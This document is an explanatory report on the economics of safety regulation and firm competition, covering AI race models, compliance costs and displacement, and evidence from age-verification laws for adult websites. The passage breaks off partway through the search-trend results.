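# Safety Requirements and Competition Between Firms: When Compliance Is a Disadvantage and When a Safety Capability Is an Advantage

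## What a safety requirement costs, and when it hurts the firms that comply

A safety requirement is a rule that a product must have a given safety feature or pass a safety test. Governments write such rules for cars, medicines, power plants and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Firms also set them for themselves. Complying takes money and time, and the feature may make the product slower or more annoying to use. If a competitor sells the same thing without the feature, some customers may buy that instead.

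A common worry in the debate on AI regulation is that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, raises this possibility. An older and less charitable idea from antitrust economics is that a firm may welcome a costly rule because the rule costs its rivals more. The same rule can have both effects, and simple arithmetic is a good guide to which one to expect.

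### Four kinds of cost

The safety tax is the money, time, performance and customers a firm gives up to make its product safer. For AI systems, many researchers call this the "alignment tax", where alignment means making a system behave as people intend. The entry *Alignment tax* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, treats the two terms as equivalent and measures the tax relative to an unaligned system. Any company tests its product to some degree, so only what it gives up beyond that counts as tax.

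Part of the cost of complying with a safety requirement is fixed, meaning that a firm pays it however many customers it has. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, divide compliance costs into administrative ones, such as paperwork, and substantive ones, such as re-engineering the product. Paperwork costs are mostly fixed. A bill of $100,000 comes to $100 per customer for a firm with 1,000 customers and ten cents for a firm with a million. In American data, though, the smallest firms don't bear the heaviest burden. Trebbi and Zhang, in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured the share of each firm's wage bill that goes on compliance tasks. The share is highest at firms with around 500 employees, where it is about 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. Fixed costs help to explain why the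 share falls from medium to large firms. The researchers also point to tiered rules and uneven enforcement, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*, and these presumably explain why the share is lower at the smallest firms.

Nobody has good figures for the cost of compliance in AI. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites older estimates that complying with the European Union's AI Act could account for up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system, or as much as €400,000 for some types of system. The official estimate for one Californian rule on risk assessments was 120 hours of work in the first year. In AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, two chatbots playing compliance officers estimated 400 to 580 hours. The chatbots' answers are weak evidence of the true figure, but the gap suggests how uncertain such estimates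 are. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to take over much of the paperwork eventually, which would reduce the fixed cost of compliance but leave physical tasks, such as guarding a data centre, about as expensive as before.

A second part of the cost rises with every unit sold. Builders of nuclear power plants pay more than other builders for ordinary materials because of quality-control rules. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that this premium is 23% of the cost of concrete and 41% of the cost of steel. An AI company that uses a smaller model to screen requests to its main one pays for screening each request. Large firms have no automatic advantage here, because the cost grows with sales.

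The cost of delay is harder to estimate. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, recalled in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that the extra training that made GPT-3 follow instructions took about nine months. Once OpenAI had the data and code, it could do the same work in three. How much such a delay hurts a firm depends on how much it would gain by being early. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list the usual first-mover advantages, which are customers who find switching inconvenient and first pick of scarce hardware, data and talent. They also acknowledge that latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that some studies find these benefits outweigh those of moving first. Their own analysis assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage, which they describe as a pessimistic scenario.

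Finally, a safety feature may make the product worse for the person using it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a speed limit on self-driving cars. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator whose cautious filters blocked some legitimate uses, while Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and spread more widely. He notes that the products differed in other ways too, so the filters may not be the reason. He also proposes converting lost quality into money by estimating how much extra computing the safer model needs to match the less safe one. If it must produce two answers every time and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. The tax can also be negative. In OpenAI's tests of that period, people preferred the answers of a small model trained to follow instructions to those of a model more than a hundred times its size without that training.

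### When the cost becomes a disadvantage

Suppose firms A and B sell similar products. Each firm has 1,000 customers and makes a margin of $10 per customer, so it earns $10,000. A safety feature costs $1 per customer and bothers people enough that 10% of a firm's customers will leave for a rival without it. Prices don't change.

If A adopts the feature alone, it keeps 900 customers at a margin of $9 and earns $8,100. B picks up the other 100 and earns $11,000. Of the $1,900 A loses, $900 pays for the feature and $1,000 is the margin on the customers who left. This movement of customers from firms that comply to firms that do not is called displacement. A would lose that $1,000 even if the feature cost nothing to provide, leaving it with $9,000.

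The size of the displacement depends on how easily customers can leave. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) draws on the economics of switching costs, in which a firm gains market power over customers who would find it expensive to switch. Leike thought these costs were particularly low for developers who rent a language model over the internet, and guessed that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in that market.

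If the law requires both firms to include the feature and nobody else sells the product, customers who dislike the feature can't switch to a version without it. A and B each earn 1,000 × $9 = $9,000. Both earn less than before, but neither has gained an advantage over the other.

Even $9,000 may be too pessimistic an estimate, because firms that face the same cost can usually raise prices together. Muehlegger and Sweeney (2017) measured this effect in *Pass-Through of Own and Rival Cost Shocks*, using the American shale oil boom. The boom made crude cheaper for some refineries but left costs much the same for others, which were often close by and sold identical fuel. When a single refiner's costs rose by a dollar, its prices rose by only about five to seven cents, since its competitors had no reason to follow. When the whole industry's costs rose, prices rose by the full amount. They calculate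 that consumers would bear 96% of a carbon tax on refineries if it also applied to imports. Petrol is a nearly uniform product that people find hard to do without, so software firms can't count on the same figure.

A standard model of competition gives the same asymmetry. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, describes firms that use a common AI model and compete by choosing how much to produce. A firm's profit falls with its own costs and rises with its competitors' costs. Write *m* for the number of firms and γ for how alike their products are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). It follows from Tsoy's formula that a small cost increase cuts a firm's output by

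(2 + γ(*m* − 2)) / (2 − γ)

times as much when the firm bears it alone as when all firms bear it. For two firms with nearly identical products the ratio is close to 2. For five it is close to 5. The more crowded the market, the more it matters to have company.

Whether a firm's competitors also comply depends first on coverage, the set of competing firms the requirement legally applies to. If a third firm that the law doesn't cover takes 10% of the customers of both A and B, each is left with 900 customers at $9 and earns $8,100, the same as A earned when it acted alone. The rule also achieves less than it seems to, because 200 of the original 2,000 customers now use a product without the feature.

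Environmental economists have studied this problem for years and call it leakage. *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (Fowlie, 2009) simulated carbon regulation of California's electricity market. A rule that exempted out-of-state producers achieved about a third of the emission cuts of a complete rule, at more than twice the cost per ton. For European steel, *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* gives an illustrative leakage rate of 25 to 30%, and possibly much more. These figures come from models, not counts of customers who moved, but economists know these industries' costs and trade flows well.

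AI laws often determine coverage by the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, starts at 10<sup>26</sup>. O'Keefe and Frazier defend such thresholds as a way to confine the burden to firms that can afford it, since 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023. The thresholds leave smaller competitors exempt, but this does the covered firms little harm as long as customers do not see the smaller models as substitutes. Laws also differ in which parts of the supply chain they cover. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, SB 53 binds only developers, while an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have bound computing providers and even auditors.

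A law that covers a firm does little unless it is enforced. The enforcement gap is the share of covered firms that ignore a requirement without anyone stopping them. If the law covers both A and B, but B ignores it without penalty, A earns $8,100 and B earns $11,000, the same as if there were no law.

### What a cheaper method is worth

So far A and B have been equally good at safety. A firm has a safety capability when it has the technical ability to provide a safety feature that its rivals can't provide, or can provide only at higher cost. Suppose A finds a way to provide the feature for 20 cents per customer instead of a dollar.

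With no rule, the discovery does not help A much. If A adopts the feature alone, it still loses 100 customers and earns 900 × $9.80 = $8,820. Under a universal mandate, A earns $9,800 to B's $9,000, but that is still $200 less than A earned with no rule.

That changes if A licenses the method to B for a royalty of, say, 70 cents per customer. With the 20 cents that the method costs to run, B pays 90 cents per customer, less than the dollar it would otherwise spend, and earns $9,100. A earns $9,800 from its own customers and $700 in royalties, for a total of $10,500, which is more than it earned before the law.

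For any royalty *r*, A's profit under the mandate is $9,800 + 1,000*r*. This exceeds $10,000 when *r* is greater than $0.20, so the royalty on each of B's customers must be more than A spends on each of its own. B prefers the licence to its own method whenever *r* is below $0.80. Any royalty between $0.20 and $0.80 therefore makes A better off than it would be with no mandate, and B will agree to it.

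| Situation | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, no feature | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| A adopts alone at $1 per customer | $8,100 | $11,000 |
| Both must adopt, no other seller | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Both must adopt, uncovered third firm takes 10% from each | $8,100 | $8,100 |
| Both must adopt, no other seller, A's cost is $0.20 | $9,800 | $9,000 |
| As in the row above, and A licenses its method at $0.70 | $10,500 | $9,100 |

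A's gain depends on the law, because B's customers dislike the feature and B would pay nothing to license it without the mandate. The two firms' combined earnings fall from $20,000 to $19,600, and A's extra $500 comes out of B's loss of $900.

The gain also disappears if coverage is incomplete. With the uncovered third firm back in the market, A earns 900 × ($9.80 + *r*). To reach $10,000, it would need a royalty of about $1.31, but B would go back to its own method at 80 cents, so no deal that B would sign makes A prefer this rule. A firm with a safety capability therefore has a financial reason to want a mandate with wide coverage and strict enforcement, but little reason to want one with gaps in either.

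### What the example leaves out

Many buyers want safety and will pay for it, although the arithmetic treats the feature purely as a nuisance to them. In Tsoy's model, an AI provider's customers are themselves businesses, such as travel agencies with a booking chatbot, and they bear the cost when the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice. They will pay the provider for a safer AI model or train one further themselves. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors like this one, not catastrophic ones. In the two-firm example, the feature would pay for itself without any law if it attracted 112 of B's customers instead of repelling 100 of A's (1,112 × $9 = $10,008).

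Buyers can reward a firm for safety only if they can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers of AI can do this, and compare them to airline passengers, who cannot inspect the aircraft's software.

Liability could also make adoption worthwhile. Suppose a firm without the feature expects to pay damages of *L* per customer, and the feature removes this risk entirely. A earns $8,100 if it adopts alone and $10,000 − 1,000*L* if it does not, so it earns more by adopting once *L* exceeds $1.90. That is almost twice the price of the feature, because the expected damages must also make up for the lost customers. Liability only has this effect if courts can decide who is responsible, which was still an open question for AI systems when Askell and colleagues wrote.

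The largest omission from the profit tables is harm to outsiders. If a car's brakes fail, pedestrians and other drivers may get hurt, though they had no say in the purchase. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point about AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Neither the buyer nor the seller suffers the harm done to the victim, so neither has a commercial reason to prevent it. A mandate that costs A and B $1,000 each may spare everybody else harm worth far more than that.

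The example is also static and leaves out sequential moves, research and any prize for finishing first. Formal models of AI races, including the one in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), add these.

### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes a more general way to profit from a rule than collecting a royalty. In its model, a dominant firm competes with a fringe of small firms. When something raises the small firms' costs, they cut their output, and the dominant firm can charge more, sell more, or do some of both. Raising the small firms' costs is profitable for the dominant firm if the price at which it can sell its original output rises by more than its own average cost does. The strategy works best where customers do not cut back much as prices rise.

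In the example, a mandate adds 20 cents per unit to A's costs and a dollar to B's. If the market price then rises by 60 cents, no customers leave, and neither firm buys a licence from the other, A earns $10,400 and B earns $9,600. Under these conditions, any price rise above 20 cents leaves A better off than it was without the mandate.

Salop and Scheffman contrast raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its rivals fail. The predator has to survive the losses and can only hope to recover them later. Raising rivals' costs brings in money at once, doesn't require large reserves and works even if the rivals stay in business. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which they thought might exclude competitors while being "virtually costless to the predator". Another is an industry-wide wage agreement that hurt small firms, which relied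 on labour, more than large firms with more machinery. Their analysis mostly concerns costs that vary with output. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs* later extended the theory to fixed costs, which much regulatory paperwork imposes.

Two qualifications from the 1983 paper apply to safety rules. First, an equal cost increase can sometimes raise the profits of a whole industry, provided that barriers keep newcomers out and customers have few alternatives, so broad support for a rule among established firms does not show that the rule is cheap. Second, buyers may be better off even at a higher price if a measure makes them value the product more, as a safety standard can. A low-cost firm's support for a standard is a reason to look at the details, but it does not show whether the standard is good. Liebeler, an early critic of the theory's use in antitrust law, stressed that American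 courts had come to require proof of injury to competition and no longer accepted injury to a competitor as enough.

Leverage here means a firm's power to obtain concessions because others need what it has. Rivals may pay it royalties or leave the market, and a regulator may grant it a favourable rule or permission to sell.

The most obvious source of leverage is a patent or a trade secret. Salop and Scheffman counted patentable innovations among the scarce inputs through which one firm can raise another's costs. SawStop, for instance, held patents on a safety brake for table saws. Rivals' next-best method limits this power, and in this report's example it caps the royalty at 80 cents.

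A firm can also make a safety rule more likely to be adopted by showing that the standard is achievable. Competitors who oppose a rule usually argue that nobody can meet it, or not by the proposed date. One working product weakens that argument considerably, even if its maker holds no patent and collects no royalties. The firm profits after the rule is adopted, from lower costs or an earlier start than its competitors.

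A firm can also gain a less visible advantage by influencing how compliance is measured, since regulators often know less about the technology than the firms do. If the official test is based on one company's internal procedure, that company's product probably passes already, while its rivals have to rebuild their products or argue for a different measure.

A regulator's trust in a firm matters most where the firm needs approval before it can sell. An agency that has found a firm's data reliable may ask for fewer repeat tests and decide sooner. The firm can then start selling earlier than a less trusted competitor, even when both face the same written requirement.

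## What economic models of competing AI developers predict

Most models of AI races include a prize for finishing first, an accident that harms all the firms at once, or both. The two-firm example in the previous section has neither. The models are mathematical arguments about what self-interested firms would do under stated assumptions, not measurements of what AI companies have done. Most are solved by finding an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no firm would gain by changing its own choice alone.

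### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 in a disaster, where *e* (enmity) is how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 1, a team considers another team's safe win as bad as a disaster.

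If the *n* teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, each of them chooses

*s* = μ / (*ne*)

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, safety is one half and a disaster is as likely as not. With four such teams the probability of disaster is 75%. Two teams that mind losing only half as much take full precautions. A larger μ also helps, because cutting corners gains a team little in a race that skill mostly decides.

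In this model, disaster is more likely when every team's capability is public. The leading team can then be careful only in proportion to its lead, because more caution would give the team behind it a reason to cut safety and overtake. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, the average lead is one third, so public information raises the average probability of disaster from 1/2 to 2/3. *Information Hazards in AI Races* later found that public information is more dangerous only when a small lead is close to decisive.

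All of this depends on the race having a single winner. The other teams stop work when one team succeeds, so only the winner's precautions determine whether there is a disaster.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds market structure to the analysis. It models firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which delays the arrival of AGI but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hits every firm whether or not it caused it.

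As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. If more firms divide the same total resources, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Each firm would prefer a slower race, but a firm that slows down alone lowers its chance of winning.

Once the number of competing firms passes a critical level, the expected value of AGI turns negative even for the firm that builds it, yet the firms still race. An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the winner if all goes well, every firm loses 20 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. Winning then has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. Suppose also that there are four equal firms, and three of them will go ahead whatever the fourth does. If the fourth drops out, it expects −8, because a catastrophe would still hit it.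 If it stays in, it has a one-in-four chance of winning and expects 0.25 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −6.5. It therefore does better by racing, even though it would prefer that no firm raced.

UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, suggests that this may help explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the technology. That is one possible reading, but executives would also keep building if they thought the risk was small or trusted themselves more than their competitors.

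In this model, one firm can slow its rivals by committing to caution. A firm that spends an extra month on safety risks a rival finishing during that month. This is less likely if the strongest competitor has committed to caution, so the other firms can do more safety work too. In the earlier example, when A alone added a safety feature, the only effect was that customers moved to B. Here A's caution can leave both firms better off, because B also benefits from avoiding a catastrophe and has less reason to hurry.

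However, the commitment has to be credible. Once its rivals have slowed down, the cautious firm could gain by quietly speeding up again, and rivals who expect this will not slow down. The firm therefore needs to do something that is hard to reverse or that outsiders can check, rather than just issue a press release.

By the same reasoning, a firm may support a rule that costs it as much as it costs its rivals, because the rule removes the pressure to neglect safety. This motive differs from wanting to raise rivals' costs, and a leading AI company's support for regulation is consistent with either.

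Limits on computing power, a popular proposal, would always delay AGI in the model, but they would reduce the risk of catastrophe only when there are more firms than the critical number. With fewer firms, limits could raise the risk by removing resources that might have gone partly into safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A cautious publicly funded project could also help by slowing its private competitors. These conclusions depend on speed and safety competing for the same resources. If safety research also made a product more useful, as happened with OpenAI's instruction-following models, the trade-off would be weaker.

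### How much one firm's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect and finds it modest. In its model, each AI lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI models more capable. A faster lab is more likely to win a commercial prize but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every lab's business.

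Let *V* be the amount of accumulated catastrophe risk that one more month of delay removes. If the labs decided together, they would accept the delay whenever *V* was at least *r*, the monthly rate at which they discount later profits. A lab deciding for itself accepts it only if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of labs, κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The discount rate is multiplied by *N* because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The last term is what the lab gains by taking the prize from somebody else. With three labs and Gan's other values, a single lab wants a risk reduction of 8.3% per month of delay, and the labs together would settle for 0.25%.

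In a model of three racing labs, each lab puts half its computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A rule that binds all three lowers this to 6%. If one lab alone adopts the same restraint, the other two cut back less than it does, from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe is 57%. One lab's restraint achieves about 27% of the rule's reduction in risk.

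If one lab slows down slightly, its rivals may speed up. Each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to slow down. But the rivals also become each other's main competition, and a month's head start may shift their odds by more, which gives them a reason to speed up. In a nearly even race between *N* labs, the first effect is larger only when the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a lab keeps without winning. This is always true with two labs. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times as much, and with four, more than eight times. A commitment to caution is therefore more likely to slow a single close rival than several.

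Gan's percentages depend on his assumptions, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts. He took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that labs would spend half their computing power on research. When he starts from 25% instead, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The comparison between acting alone and acting together is more informative than either figure.

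In this model, a safety requirement reduces risk much less if it doesn't also limit speed. If every lab must raise its safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs offset some of the added safety by going faster. Capability research rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. With the same safety work and a common limit on capability research, the chance would fall to 4%.

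A firm's restraint can slow its rivals only if they notice it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses this condition in a model where two firms keep advancing their technology until each decides to stop for good. The danger lasts as long as either continues, and a firm that stops still earns profits from what it has already built. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does, but neither wants to be first. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both halt at a bounded level of technology, because a firm that stops knows its rival will follow. If they find out slowly, there are equilibria in which both continue until disaster occurs. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it makes an early stop more effective as a signal but also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that the other has stopped first. A firm also keeps going if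 it strongly suspects that its rival will never stop.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two evenly matched firms pause when their technology is only a little ahead of what safety research can handle, and race when it is far ahead. In this model, each increase in the gap adds less risk than the last, so a firm already far beyond the safe level adds little danger by going further. An agreement to pause would therefore be easier to reach early, before the gap grows large.

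### The most reckless competitor sets the level

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists behind the AGI model, reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors. It starts from the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In the model, each player decides how tightly to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe in which everyone loses 1. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize worth π to the winner, and more powerful technology improves a player's odds. The only disadvantage of tighter restrictions is a lower chance of winning the prize.

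In this model, whether a catastrophe happens depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses. A player with stricter restrictions is therefore less likely to win but makes nobody safer, so it does better by loosening them. In equilibrium, all players choose the same restrictions, and the player who values winning most determines how strict they can be. However cautious the others are, the result is the same. If a small technical advantage is decisive enough, the players impose no restrictions, even when winning is worth very little to them.

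A rule that covers every firm except the most reckless gives no protection against a catastrophe of this kind. In the earlier example with an uncovered third firm, by contrast, the rule still protected the customers who stayed with A and B.

Adding competitors makes the players less reckless. With many rivals, a slightly stronger technology does little to change who wins. Polborn's equilibrium condition implies that the temptation to loosen restrictions is proportional to

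(*N* − 1)π / (*N*(*N* + π))

for *N* players. If winning is worth half as much as avoiding catastrophe (π = 0.5), this falls from 0.10 with two players to 0.07 with five. The result depends on the size of the prize. For π above 1, three players are more tempted than two, so the claim that two rivals are the worst case holds only if players care more about avoiding catastrophe than about winning.

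Having no restrictions is always an equilibrium, because no player gains by being careful when another isn't. Polborn notes that this bad outcome disappears if players move in turn and see each other's choices. An early mover can then lead the others to be cautious, but only as cautious as the most reckless player will accept.

### Releasing too early, or waiting for somebody else

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study the decision to release a product whose safety is uncertain. Two firms each have an AI system and two periods to sell it. Each firm can release its system in the first period and learn from experience whether it is safe, or spend that period testing it. Tests catch only some unsafe systems. A monopolist earns 1 per period from a safe system, but pays *L* in liability for an unsafe one and then withdraws it. When both firms sell, they split these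 amounts equally, unless one released first and kept a larger share of the market.

The outcome depends on the quality of the tests, the size of the head start and how alike the two systems are. The table applies the model's formulas to two cases. In both, *L* is 5, the second period counts as much as the first, and the systems are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. In the first case, the systems have a 20% chance of being unsafe, tests catch every fault and the early firm keeps 80% of the market. In the second, the chance is 25%, tests catch 72% of unsafe systems and the early firm keeps 55% of the market.

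| A firm's expected profit if | Perfect tests, large head start | Weaker tests, small head start |
|---|---|---|
| Both release now | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| It releases now and its rival waits | 0.44 | −0.09 |
| It waits and its rival releases now | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Both wait | 0.40 | 0.07 |

In the first case, each firm does better by releasing now, whatever the other does. Both therefore release early and earn 0.30 each, although they would have earned 0.40 each by finishing their tests. This race to the bottom is more likely the more similar the systems are, because if one is safe, the other tends to be safe too, and a head start is worth most to a firm whose competitor will also have a working system.

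In the second case, neither firm wants to release first, because a firm that waits can learn whether its own system is safe by seeing whether its rival's fails. Both firms wait and earn 0.07 each, although they would have earned 0.13 each by releasing together. A law that imposed a testing period would raise profits in the first case and change nothing in the second.

Entry can be too low to maximize the firms' joint profit but still high enough for everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that when an unsafe release would do great harm to outsiders, society is usually better off if neither firm releases early. They also show that courts shouldn't necessarily make a firm pay for all the harm it causes, because it doesn't receive all the benefit it creates. If the harm to society is *D* and consumers gain *C* for every unit of profit, a monopolist chooses the socially best time to release when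 its liability is *D*/(1 + *C*). With two firms, liability alone may not prevent a race, so Choi and colleagues argue for direct regulation based on risk assessment.

The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system without further damage. That assumption fits a faulty chatbot or self-driving car better than it fits the permanent catastrophes in the race models.

### Rules that bind only some firms

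Many AI products involve two companies, a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for customers such as hospitals or law firms. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines which of the two a safety rule should cover. In the paper's economic model, the developer first invests in performance and safety, then the specialist adds to both. The companies share the revenue, which rises with both performance and safety. The rule sets a minimum level of safety.

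A weak rule that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe. Suppose each unit of safety adds $1 to revenue, the two firms share revenue equally, and adding *x* units costs a firm *x*²/100 dollars. Each firm gets 50 cents per unit, so it stops at 25 units, when the next unit would cost more than 50 cents. The product has 50 units of safety, and each firm earns $18.75 from them after costs.

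Now the law requires the specialist's finished product to have at least 40 units of safety, fewer than the 50 it already has. The developer can now stop investing in safety and leave the specialist to supply all 40 units. The developer's income falls from $25 to $20, but it saves $6.25 and comes out $1.25 ahead. The specialist is left with $4. The rule has reduced safety from 50 units to 40 and moved the whole cost to the specialist. A floor of 30 units would change nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by letting safety drop that far.

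A stricter rule on both firms can leave both better off. If the developer must supply 50 units and the finished product must have 100, each firm spends $25 and receives $50, for a profit of $25, more than it earned without a rule. Without the rule, neither firm invests this much, because half the revenue from its investment goes to the other firm.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rules backfire across a broad class of such models, provided that the market rewards at least some investment in both safety and performance. They also find that a rule on the developer alone never backfires. For a rule to backfire, the developer must know it in advance and be able to rely on the specialist to make up any shortfall in safety. The developer can't rely on this if the floor is so high that the specialist would leave the market.

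Covering only some of the competitors can also help newcomers, as Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, show. An established company has a reputation to protect and must keep its model's safety error below a limit τ. A new company faces a looser limit because fewer people are watching it. Both train a model on data, and what is best for performance partly conflicts with what is best for safety. Let *D* now stand for the size of that conflict. Even with unlimited data, the established company has a performance error of

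(√*D* − √τ)²

for any limit below *D*. If *D* is 1 and the limit is 0.25, the error is 0.25. Tightening the limit to 0.04 raises the error to 0.64. A newcomer that can concentrate on performance needs only enough data to get below that figure, so the stricter the demands on the established company, the less data the newcomer needs.

Easier entry is usually good for customers, but in this case the newcomer wins them with a less safe product. This is a form of displacement in which customers leave because safety has made the older product worse at its job, not because the safety feature itself annoys them. The newcomer would lose this advantage if it had to meet the same limit. By this reasoning, exempting small developers from a safety law would both promote competition and undermine the law more than the saved paperwork suggests.

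### Where the models disagree

The models disagree most clearly about how rivals respond when one firm slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, whether they do depends on the size of the prize and the number of labs. In Polborn's, one firm's caution has no effect on the others if all firms choose at the same time. The best evidence would be a long and costly delay at one company for reasons unrelated to its competitors. It would support Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' prediction if the other companies then postponed releases or lengthened their tests, and count against it if they brought releases forward. A delay that follows an accident would be weak evidence, since the accident gives every company the same reason to be careful.

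The models also differ on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. In two of them, existing companies spend a smaller share of their resources on safety when a new competitor enters, while in Polborn's they spend a larger share, as long as avoiding catastrophe matters more than winning. Researchers could test these predictions by comparing the shares before and after a major entry or merger, but only if companies published how they divide their computing power.

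Firms' behavior after a competitor's launch would show whether they are racing to release or waiting to learn from someone else's experience. Racing firms end their own testing early. Firms that are waiting to learn delay their release until the first product has been on the market for a while, and they delay longest when that product is similar to their own and something goes wrong with it.

The backfiring result is the easiest to check. If a law applies to companies that adapt AI models but not to the developers, researchers could run the same safety tests on the developers' unmodified models before and after it takes effect. Worse results afterward would fit the theory, particularly if models sold in places without such a law showed no decline.

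Laboratory experiments are a cheaper but weaker test of these models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with AI language models in a game in which companies choose between a safe step of 1 and an unsafe step of 1.5 in each round. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and the company in front at the end wins a prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* finds that falling behind leads to unsafe choices, which would fit most of the race models. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse*, however, a company that takes unsafe steps risks only its own winnings. The game therefore can't show how people behave when one competitor's mistake would ruin them all, which is the situation that most of these models describe.

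## Age checks on adult websites: where visitors go when only some sites comply

Age-verification laws for pornography provide unusually direct evidence about displacement, the loss of customers to rivals that don't comply. Some of the largest sites obeyed the American laws or withdrew, while others ignored them, and researchers measured how visitors responded.

### What the laws require

Louisiana's law requiring age checks on adult websites took effect in January 2023. Three years later, 25 states had such a law in force, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), and the Supreme Court had upheld the Texas law by six votes to three. Most of these laws cover sites on which at least a third of the content is pornographic. Sites must verify that each visitor is 18 or older, and a checkbox is not enough. Visitors usually have to upload a government ID, enter credit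 card details or let software estimate their age from their face. In Texas and Louisiana, fines can reach thousands of dollars a day.

The UK's Online Safety Act has required all pornography sites to use "highly effective" age checks since 25 July 2025. The maximum penalty is £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, according to Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures*.

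A visitor who doesn't want to show a passport can easily go elsewhere. Most of the big sites are "tube sites", which offer large libraries of free videos and earn money from advertising and premium subscriptions. Someone who leaves a free site loses no money and can open a similar one in seconds. Leaving also avoids the risk that a leak will connect their name with pornography. Visitors can also get around the check with a virtual private network (VPN), which can make someone in Texas appear to be in California.

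Pornhub, the market leader, introduced age checks in Louisiana but blocked all visitors from nearly every other state that passed a law requiring them. XVideos and XNXX, which share a Czech parent company, kept operating without checks. The laws applied to them too, but enforcement was lacking.

### What people searched for

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of age-verification laws on searches using Google Trends, which scores a search term's popularity from 0 to 100, where 100 is its busiest week. To estimate how searches would have developed without a law, the paper uses synthetic control, which combines data from states without a law into an artificial state whose earlier searches closely match those of the state being studied. Any difference between the two after the law takes effect counts as the law's effect.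 The main results use a version of this method that handles many states whose laws start on different dates.

| Search term | Change in points (95% interval) | Change over three months |
|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | −33.8 (−35.0 to −32.6) | −51% |
| XVideos | +27.9 (+26.8 to +30.4) | +48.1% |
| VPN | +13.3 (+10.0 to +16.7) | +23.6% |
| "porn" | +3.5 (+2.8 to +4.6) | +4.3% |

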